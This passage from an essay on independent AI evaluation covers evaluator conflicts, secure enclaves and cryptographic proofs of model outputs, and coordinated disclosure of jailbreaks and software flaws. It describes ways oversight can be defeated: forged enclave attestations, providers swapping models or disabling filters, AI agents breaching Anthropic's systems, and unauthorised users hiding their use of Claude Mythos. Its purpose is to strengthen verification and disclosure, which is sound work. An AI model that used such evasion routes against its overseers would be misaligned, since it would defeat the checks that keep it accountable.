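The restrictions also affect employees, who risk their jobs if they misjudge what they may say. OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. Such an accusation can cover passing on a training method, which exposes a business secret, or revealing a concealed safety failure, which the evaluator needs to know about. Formal permission to speak would protect an employee who reveals a safety failure, but only if the company did not have to approve each conversation first.

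### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges doubts that METR can act as a serious check even with full access. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards accountants must meet, some METR staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

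METR's critical reviews weaken the first objection but not the last. A bank supervisor has legal powers and stays even if the bank dislikes its findings, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. An evaluator in that position may soften a criticism to keep its access, even if nobody asks it to. METR's record gives no sign of this, though readers would struggle to detect it in a heavily redacted report.

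Money creates other conflicts. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Its partnership with Accenture is harder to reconcile with that principle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and that the question of how to fund independent evaluation remains unsettled. At OpenAI, Goodfire's position is the most ambiguous. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he thinks it looks much like contract work. It may well make models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check.

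An open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), sets out five requirements:

- Evaluators must be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
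- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and have unfiltered contact with the company's board.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue even after such conclusions.
- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

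More than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some of them work for METR or Transluce and so have a stake in wider access, though they signed in a personal capacity.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to the Forum's standard for access, but OpenAI's pilots do not. OpenAI does well on variety, with four organisations working on different questions, and Transluce's contact with the board committee is the kind the Forum wants. Protection against retaliation is the hardest to find in either company's terms, because evaluators whose access depends on the company's goodwill can lose that access for any reason. The letter also contains nothing specific about protecting employees who speak to evaluators.

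The Forum would allow redactions to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, through a time-limited process. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment went further than that. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's actual redactions also went beyond what the Forum would allow.

### Misuse secrets and business secrets

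Anthropic says it can't publish everything that bears on safety because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. These two kinds of information call for different treatment. Instructions for getting past a safeguard become more dangerous with every additional reader and may stay dangerous for years. A training method threatens Anthropic's business only if it reaches a competitor, and it loses its value once competitors work it out for themselves.

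The reason Anthropic gave for redacting METR's assessment falls between these categories. If AI research is already moving dangerously fast, as Amodei has argued, helping other developers speed up could harm everyone. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead. A company that cared only about its profits would redact the same passages and could give the same explanation, so readers can't tell from the explanation which motive prevailed.

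Cotra argues that competitors learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because sharing detailed information in private is legally and socially difficult. A company that finds a better way to monitor its models therefore has a reason to publish it so that competitors can copy it, even at some commercial cost. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a method for training stronger models faster. METR's assessment was about the speed of research, so Anthropic had a better case for redactions there than it would have in a study of its monitors.

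That argument is stronger against publication than against confidential disclosure. In late November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. The letter did not mention misuse by criminals or hostile states. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

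Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz has similarly backed the idea that Congress should subpoena the full report.

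Byrne has the stronger argument. A committee of legislators does not train AI models, so letting it read the report would not speed up anyone's AI development unless the contents leaked. Each new reader makes a leak more likely, and Parliament's systems may be easier to break into than Anthropic's. Anthropic could reduce this risk by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report on its premises without taking a copy. It already shares far more sensitive material with METR this way.

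## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

Embedded evaluators have to learn a developer's secrets before they can judge its models. Two technical approaches aim to produce results that outsiders can trust without anyone reading those secrets. One runs the test inside protected hardware, and the other attaches a mathematical proof to the result.

Many evaluations involve two secrets, the developer's weights and the evaluator's test. An ordinary interface protects only the weights.

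### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Nuclear inspectors face half of this problem, because only the country that owns the warhead has a design to hide. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to confirm that an object is a real warhead without recording what is inside it.

The inspector sends neutrons through the object towards a grid of detectors. The counts would normally form an image of the warhead, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host country secretly preloads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count a real warhead would produce. Suppose the total is 1,000 and a real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach a particular detector. The host preloads that detector with 700, so it ends at 1,000, like all the others. The inspector sees a uniform grid and learns nothing about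 the design. If a fake lets 450 neutrons reach that detector, the count ends at 1,150.

A host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake. The inspector therefore also tests a reference warhead, for example one from a deployed missile, and decides at random which of two sealed sets of detectors goes with which object. A host that prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of getting caught in each round, and a 1 in 32 chance of getting through five rounds undetected. The method shows that the two objects match, but the inspector needs separate grounds for believing that the reference warhead is genuine.

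### How an enclave evaluation works

A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's owner. The chip encrypts what it writes to main memory, so an administrator who looks there finds only scrambled data. An evaluation could run like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that takes the weights and the test as inputs and returns one specified result. Each side reads the code and computes its hash.
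2. The machine loads the program, and the chip issues an attestation, a signed statement of which code the enclave is running. The signature depends on a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and compare the hash with their own.
3. The developer uploads the encrypted weights and the evaluator uploads the encrypted test. Each sends its decryption key over a connection that only the enclave can read.
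4. The enclave runs the model on the test and grades the answers.
5. The program releases the agreed result, such as a percentage, and erases everything else.

If the developer changes a single line of the grading code, the hash changes and the evaluator withholds its key. The dangerous transcripts are also deleted at the end, so nobody has to store them. Unlike hashed answer keys, an enclave can protect answers that are easy to guess.

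### Trials with real models

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that safety evaluations often require evaluators and developers to exchange sensitive information, which creates risks for both. In 2024, OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and AISI, notable mainly because it included both a leading developer and a government tester.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) extended the idea to a model's users. Its prototype ran standard benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside protected hardware, and its design lets users check that they are using the model that passed the audit.

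OpenMined has since announced a larger step in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, where "double-blind" means that neither side sees the other's secret. According to Good Ventures, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on evaluating frontier models with enclaves and its PySyft software. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined, partly to inform voluntary standards.

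*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on cost. Both researchers work at Tinfoil. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain used Tinfoil's enclave service to examine GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters. The model ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips. An evaluator could record and alter activations and obtain some gradients, while controls limited what left the enclave.

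Protection added 6.7% to GLM-5.1's running time in ordinary use, but 33.4% with the interpretability tool attached. The reason is the traffic between the machine's main processor and its graphics chips, which the enclave has to encrypt. Producing one token takes hundreds of instructions. Normally the software records the whole sequence and replays it with a single command, but the tool has to copy out activations after each layer, so it switches this shortcut off. A second set of timings separates the two effects:

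| Set-up | Protection off | Protection on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Shortcut off, no interpretability tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Interpretability tool attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The percentages understate the full slowdown from looking inside the model. A protected run with the tool took 2.168 ÷ 0.445 ≈ 4.9 times as long as an ordinary run, mostly because of the lost shortcut. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could keep the shortcut for layers that the evaluator isn't examining. Even without that improvement, a fivefold slowdown is usually acceptable for an audit, so speed is no longer a strong objection to enclaves. But anyone can download GLM-5.1, so the trial did not test whether a developer would entrust secret weights to the hardware.

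### Where enclaves are weak

**Physical attacks.** An enclave is supposed to protect secrets from the machine's owner, but the owner can open the case and attack the hardware. Researchers published several attacks of this kind in 2025. One of them, TEE.fail, used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory, recover secret keys and forge attestations. A forged attestation is especially dangerous because it can make an ordinary computer appear to be an enclave, and a developer could then send its model weights there. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks.

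The developer and evaluator can reduce this risk by choosing carefully where to keep the machine. If the developer hosts it, the weights never leave the developer's premises and a physical attack mainly threatens the test. Hosting it with the evaluator exposes the weights to such an attack. Stolen weights would usually do more harm than a leaked test, so the developer is normally the better host. A guarded data centre run by a neutral organisation may be safer for a test that contains classified weapons knowledge.

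**Trust in the chip maker.** Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation shifts trust to the manufacturer's master keys, its low-level software and the chip's resistance to indirect leaks. *Attestable Audits* also acknowledges the dependence on hardware providers. Attestation ties the test to particular chips as well, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. The manufacturer acts as the neutral third party in Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control, an arrangement that works only while both sides trust that party.

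The enclave hides everything except what the program releases, but those results can leak information about the model. A score on 1,000 yes-or-no questions has 1,001 possible values, which is just under 10 bits of information. GLM-5.1's weights would fill about 6 trillion bits at 8 bits each, so nobody could copy them out through scores. But 10 bits are enough to reveal how many layers a model has, so the developer still has to inspect the program for disguised leaks, as it would with an ordinary interface. People also have to decide how much leakage is acceptable.

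A fixed program works well for a fixed test, but evaluators looking for unknown flaws choose what to try next after seeing the last answer, and each new program needs another review and attestation. Pour Demain's design reduces this burden by approving a set of operations in advance, which the evaluator can then combine. An evaluator could also chat with the model through an encrypted connection, but the developer then couldn't read the conversation to check for attempted theft. Agent tests are an even worse fit because someone has to watch them live. If the enclave hides the run from the developer's monitors, the agreed program must include its own monitor that can raise an alarm.

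### Proving a score without revealing the weights

Cryptographic proofs can let a verifier rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It later publishes a result and a zero-knowledge proof that the result came from the committed weights. The proof reveals nothing else.

A toy model with two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, shows how this can work. For each weight w, the developer picks a random number r, called a mask, and computes

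C = 2ʷ × 3ʳ, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23

With masks 5 and 7, the commitments are C₁ = 12 and C₂ = 8. The developer publishes both commitments and keeps the weights and masks secret. The evaluator can't work out the weights without the masks, because every possible value of w gives the same C with some mask.

The evaluator then sends two questions, each a pair of numbers: (1, 1) and (1, 0). The model multiplies the first number by w₁ and the second by w₂ and adds the results, which gives 5 and 3. The score is the total, 8. Because the questions add up to (2, 1), the score must equal 2w₁ + w₂. The developer reveals the score and the masks combined in the same way, 2 × 5 + 7 = 17. The evaluator, again keeping only remainders, checks that two numbers agree:

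- From the commitments: C₁² × C₂ = 12² × 8, which leaves 2.
- From the claimed score and combined mask: 2⁸ × 3¹⁷, which also leaves 2.

If the developer claimed a score of 9 with the same mask, the second number would be 4 and the check would fail. A dishonest developer could find a different mask that makes 9 fit, but only because these numbers are tiny. With numbers hundreds of digits long, finding such a mask is practically impossible.

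Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the evaluator has learned only that 2w₁ + w₂ = 8. If a second test has questions that add up to (1, 1) and the developer proves a score of 5, the evaluator also learns that w₁ + w₂ = 5. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives w₁ = 3, so w₂ = 2. The two results together reveal the whole model, even though both proofs worked perfectly. Real models have billions of weights, so a few scores reveal only a tiny fraction of them, but a proof does not make a revealing result safe to publish.

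The developer also had to see the questions to compute the answer, so a proof of this kind hides only the weights, whereas an enclave can hide both the weights and the questions. If the developer commits to a model before receiving the test, it can't train that model on the questions, but the questions are no longer secret afterwards.

Some steps in a real language model, such as choosing the largest of many numbers, don't reduce to sums, so the toy check isn't enough. Proof systems express every step as an equation between whole numbers. Some then encode the record of the calculation so that any false step affects much of the encoded record. The prover commits to the encoded record with hashes and reveals a few randomly chosen parts, which would almost certainly expose a false calculation. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier.

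### From small models to FlashProve

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* (2024), South and colleagues applied such proofs to test scores. Their system covered several kinds of model, up to small transformers. A developer could publish a proof of how a model performed on a dataset while keeping its weights hidden. A user who later doubted an answer could challenge the developer to prove that the answer came from the same weights.

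*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) extends verification back to training. The developer commits to the training data as well as the weights and proves that training on those data produced that model. An auditor can then ask questions about the hidden data that a test score cannot answer, such as whether they include a particular copyrighted work, and receive an answer with a proof.

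Such methods required too much computation to be practical for large language models. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best zero-knowledge proofs for language models as thousands of times slower than simply running the model.

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a user can't tell from a reply alone whether the promised model wrote it, because a routing service may have substituted a cheaper one or an attacker may have tampered with the text. With FlashProve, the provider commits to a model and attaches a proof to each reply.

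Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open model that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). One H100 then proves about 110 tokens a second in batches of 24 requests (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Proving a single request runs at 17.41 tokens a second, so a 1,024-token request takes about a minute. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Maverick (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*).

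Proving still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. That is a large overhead for a service with millions of customers, but it is manageable for a test. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each taking up one full request. At 110 tokens a second, generating the proofs would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. At 17 seconds per proof, the evaluator could check them all in under five hours on an ordinary 24-thread processor.

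### What a FlashProve proof covers

Each FlashProve proof covers at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. By default, it shows only that one particular token is the committed model's top choice to follow the preceding text. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser rule than requiring each to be the top choice. This account comes from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing system. *Sable* adds that FlashProve does not check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that most chatbots use. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened text still passes.

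The proof also applies to a converted version of the model rather than the original. Chips normally run models with rounded decimals, and the last digits can change with the order of the calculations. A proof needs one exact answer, so FlashProve converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg reports that this version's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. For a benchmark, the evaluator can test the whole-number version and report that score, but a provider that serves the ordinary version will sometimes be unable to prove an honest reply.

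Other systems make different compromises:

| System | Model tested | What a proof covers | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | By default, one token after up to 1,024 tokens of text, in a whole-number version of the model | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | A whole reply, including sampling, in a whole-number version, with up to 16,384 tokens | No |
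| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | Random samples of the calculation the provider actually ran | By design, though part of the security argument remains open |

Sable proves a 4,096-token request for about 6.4 cents. Each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would give away secret weights, so Solberg recommends the present version for open-weight models. FlashProve-Next avoids the stand-in but allows some cheating. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Stricter settings cost more, and Song chose the defaults to catch common cheats, such as sending the whole request to a cheaper model.

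For a safety audit, FlashProve's exact answer about a slightly different model is more useful than an approximate answer about the served one, because the evaluator can measure how much the two models disagree. The 1,024-token limit is the more serious restriction, because leading models often reason for far longer than that before answering, and a hacking exercise such as AISI's would not fit.

Anyone relying on FlashProve must take some of its correctness on trust. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false statements and hides the weights. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and no formal proof covers the program that produces the proofs. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

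### Was it a good test, and is it the deployed model?

An enclave or a proof can guarantee that a program calculated a score correctly, but a badly designed test still gives a misleading score. OpenAI read transcripts from its protein test and found a label that gave away answers. An enclave that erased the transcripts would have certified the inflated score, and nobody could have found the cause. Evaluators can reduce this risk by first running the program openly on a public model and reading everything it produces. They would still miss a fault that only the secret model can exploit, so it's also worth letting a trusted person inspect a sample of the real transcripts inside the protected system.

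Customers also need to know that the model they use is the one the evaluator tested. Researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version is running, and that such proof would be commercially useful, partly because it would reveal tampering by insiders. The developer could publish one cryptographic commitment to the model, use it for the evaluation, and then prove that replies to customers came from the model it covers. This resembles the warhead method, with the evaluated model as the reference.

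Proving every reply would be too expensive, but a provider could prove a random sample. A proof takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of generating the reply, so proving one reply in 1,000 would add 7% to 9.5% to the cost of running the service. If the provider secretly used a different model for 1% of replies, and an outsider picked 300 replies at random after they were sent, the chance that at least one came from the wrong model would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

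This works only if honest replies pass. If a provider serves the ordinary 16-bit model and FlashProve checks one top-choice token per reply, the disagreement rates Solberg reports imply that 20 to 28 honest replies among the 300 would fail, far more than the three replies from the wrong model. The provider would need to serve the whole-number version, as Solberg recommends for Sable, or accept a looser check that makes cheating easier.

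Matching weights would not prove that the product is the one the evaluator tested, because the system prompt, filters and tools can change while the weights stay the same. A company could switch off the filter that blocks help with biological weapons and still prove that every reply came from the evaluated model. Attestation can cover the filter if it is part of the code in the enclave, and a proof can cover it if the developer commits to the filter and proves that it ran. FlashProve covers only the language model.

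## Staged disclosure of findings

Enclaves and proofs limit what people learn during a test. Once an evaluator finds a flaw, someone still has to decide who to tell first and how much to tell them. Software security has long dealt with this problem.

### How software researchers disclose a flaw

In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer. The maintainer confirms and repairs the flaw, and the finder then publishes the details. The main dispute is over who sets the publication date. Researchers at Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, had let maintainers choose the date for more than a decade. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore adopted a 90-day deadline, after which it publishes even if the flaw hasn't been repaired.

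AI is now shortening these deadlines. In November 2026, Silvanovich announced in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) that Project Zero would cut its limit to 30 days by 2028. Language models help attackers find the same flaws sooner. They also help attackers work out a flaw from its patch almost as soon as the patch is public, so users no longer get much protection from the extra 30 days that the team used to allow for installing it. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar cut for flaws that the company finds in other people's software.

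| | Project Zero, old rule | Project Zero, new rule | Anthropic, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 90 days | 90 days, then 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others |
| Extension | 14 days if a repair is nearly ready | None, with rare exceptions | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | Google's separate policy | 7 days, with a possible 7 more |
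| Full details after a repair | 30 days later | At the normal deadline | Usually 30 days later |

### Do deadlines speed up repair?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a body acting in the public interest that sets the protected period before a flaw is disclosed. In the model, the length of this period influences how quickly and how well the software's maker repairs the flaw.

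Project Zero's record suggests that disclosure deadlines work. By July 2025, it had reported 2,131 flaws under a 90-day deadline, and maintainers had repaired 95.5% of them before it published them. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015, when the team began allowing 14-day extensions, maintainers had repaired 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. One company's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

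These figures have no comparison group, and few companies would ignore a report from Google. Project Zero also acknowledges that some companies fixed the flaws it reported ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Silvanovich reports that companies raised the same concern about the shorter deadlines, and added that a company that can't meet a deadline may stop trying. Project Zero is phasing in the shorter deadlines for these reasons.

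A disclosure deadline can do less to speed up a repair when the maintainer is a volunteer with no time. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share should rise. But the survey *SoK* found that software flaws typically took at least 96 days to repair, so a 30-day limit could make many flaws public before they are repaired. Anthropic tries to prevent this by suggesting repairs where it can and by agreeing on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

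### The cost of waiting

While a maintainer works on a repair, someone else may find the same flaw. If others rediscover it at a constant rate of λ a month, the chance that at least one has done so after t months is

1 − e^(−λt)

At a hypothetical rate of 0.1 events a month, the chance of at least one event within three months is 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. The table also includes a hypothetical rate of 0.5 a month.

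| Wait | Rate of 0.1 a month | Rate of 0.5 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 39% |
| 2 months | 18% | 63% |
| 3 months | 26% | 78% |

Nobody knows how often flaws are rediscovered, but Anthropic says it sees more rediscoveries as models improve. In one 2026 case, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim agreed with several Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days while they prepared repairs. Others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor was ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day (The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*).

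The length of the wait matters more than the table suggests, because an early rediscovery also leaves an attacker more time to use the flaw. If the secret lasts T months, a second finder holds it for an average of

T − (1 − e^(−λT)) ÷ λ

months before publication, counting the cases without a second finder as zero. At the rate of 0.1, that is about 12 days for a three-month wait and 1.5 days for a one-month wait. Cutting the wait to a third therefore cuts this hidden exposure to about an eighth.

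The saving disappears if the repair isn't ready in time. Suppose the maintainer would need three months if left alone, and the finder publishes after one month. Publishing early reduces total exposure only if the repair follows within about 11 days. Even this assumes that telling everyone about the flaw is no worse than someone secretly rediscovering it, and it is usually worse.

Project Zero has argued that publishing a few unpatched flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably have used a different flaw. That argument is weaker now that AI models can do some of the skilled work. It doesn't apply to a jailbreak, because the published prompt is the whole attack.

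### Adapting the steps to AI

Attacks often work on several companies' models, so a flaw in one model may affect many developers. Project Zero normally shares a report only with the maintainer, because it found that wider sharing led to leaks, slower repairs and arguments over who should be included. When a weakness runs through many projects, Anthropic aims to tell everyone affected before it publishes, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Wider sharing suits jailbreaks better, since a developer can't block one it doesn't know about. The finder can limit leaks by testing each model first and sending each developer only the attacks that work on its own model, as Dziemian and colleagues did after their competition.

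No single channel reaches every developer. FLARE-AI is a proposal for a common reporting system. 0DIN's *Claude 4.5 Sonnet*, a page from an outside reporting service, lists 56 flaws that 22 researchers reported in that model. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* asks AI organisations whether they let a wide range of people report flaws and reward those who do. The answers may embarrass a company that has no such channel, but the framework doesn't pass flaw reports to anyone.

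**Confirmation.** A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so the developer may try an attack once, see a refusal and dismiss the report. The finder needs to state the exact model version, the settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes.

**Repair.** Deciding whether a flaw is fixed is hard even for ordinary software. Project Zero often had to contact a company several times to agree on it. Under the new rule it still tracks repairs, but Silvanovich says they no longer affect the publication date. For a model, repair is usually a matter of degree. Suppose a jailbreak worked in 40 of 100 attempts before retraining and works in 1 of 100 afterwards. An attacker who can try 100 times still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A developer that calls a flaw repaired should therefore say how often the attack still works, including on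 reworded versions that the finder has withheld from the developer.

A fix may also be slow to reach products built on downloaded weights. Willis (2025) describes a similar delay with computer chips, where a supplier has a fix but the companies that use its parts haven't yet passed it on. To help those companies prepare, Project Zero began publishing a notice of each flaw within about a week of reporting it. The notice lists the supplier, the product and the dates, but leaves out the technical details.

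**Publication.** OpenAI (2026) released information in stages after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 21 July, it said that they had used an unknown flaw in "third-party software", which it had reported privately to the maker. A week later it named the product, Artifactory, without explaining how the flaw worked, and its full findings followed in August. For a jailbreak, a similar schedule might look like this:

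| Information | Who gets it | When |
|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists, which model it affects, and the deadline | Everyone | Within about a week |
| Severity | Everyone | Once the developer has had a chance to confirm it |
| The general type of attack, and how often it works before and after the repair | Everyone | After the repair or at the deadline |
| Working prompts or code | Affected developers and government testers | At once |
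| Working prompts or code | Everyone | Only when no widely used model is still vulnerable |

The first row suits a dangerous capability less well than a jailbreak. Everyone assumes that any model has some jailbreak, so an attacker learns little when an evaluator announces another. But an attacker who hears that a particular model is good at one step of making a weapon learns which model to use and what to ask. The evaluator could instead start by announcing only that it has a serious finding in biology.

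### Bug bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws under published rules. In the terms of its programme, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish what they find. It also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have the company's written confirmation. The request sets no deadline for Anthropic's reply. The 30- and 45-day limits apply to flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software, and generally not to flaws outsiders report to Anthropic.

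Testers also need legal protection, because breaking into a system without permission can be a crime even if the tester means well. Many companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the company's rules. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but that policy doesn't stop companies from suing.

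The company sets the conditions for this protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, for example, requires testers to obey all applicable laws and excludes residents of countries under US sanctions. In return, Anthropic promises to take good-faith reports seriously and evaluate them promptly. A company can't waive other people's rights, so its permission may not protect a tester who reaches its systems through a supplier's software.

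### The Cathedral dispute

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had used third-party software to enter Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The fullest account is 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), which relays reporting by the Washington Post. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to government and business.

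Cathedral ran its agents under Anthropic's bug bounty. The agents exploited flaws in software that several companies use for administration and sales, and reached meeting records, salary details and internal messages about advanced models. In a draft report, Cathedral said this was evidence of a serious gap between what attackers can now do and how well companies protect America's most vulnerable technology. It said it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

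Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It said the researchers did not reach customers' conversations, its AI systems' code or any model weights. Its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026). Anthropic also said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. It accused the firm of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the bounty's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside the systems.

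Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though he said every company struggles with this risk.

Much of both accounts can be true. A real weakness in office software doesn't prove that a thief could have reached the weights, and Cathedral may have found it while breaking the rules. Both sides had an interest in how serious the breach looked, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic's business depends on trust in its systems. A third party could, however, settle the accusation of incomplete disclosure by comparing Cathedral's report with Anthropic's logs. Anthropic closed the route, disabled the software until the supplier confirmed a fix, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

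### Releasing a model in stages

Staged disclosure controls who knows about a flaw, and it differs from staged release, which controls who can use a model. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, because it worried that people would use the full version to produce misleading text. OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not reverse any step. In 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but kept the weights, so it could withdraw that access.

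The two kinds of staging became entangled in Project Glasswing, the programme through which partners used Mythos to find software flaws. The partners had asked for confidentiality agreements, which also restricted what they could tell outsiders about their findings. Anthropic later loosened the agreements so that important information could reach more defenders, according to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*. Regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most financial supervisors (The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*).

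A limited release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool, but this helps only if the findings reach the people who can fix them. Outsiders may also get access without the developer noticing. Those who got into Claude Mythos gave it harmless tasks, such as building websites, to avoid attracting Anthropic's attention (Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*).

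### When delay buries a finding

A developer that asks for more time may need it to fix the problem, or may hope the finding never comes out. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and three safeguards address this.

**Fixed deadlines** are the strongest protection against endless delay because they don't require the developer's agreement. If a company refuses to repair a flaw, Project Zero publishes the details and its assessment of the refusal. But a deadline works only if the finder enforces it. In June 2026, the security company VulnCheck complained that ten of Anthropic's findings were still secret after the 90-day limit, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were still unpublished past the limit, and gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide flaws in other people's software,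 and may have been protecting users who had no repair yet. An external evaluator who depends on a developer for access has a much stronger reason to let a deadline pass.

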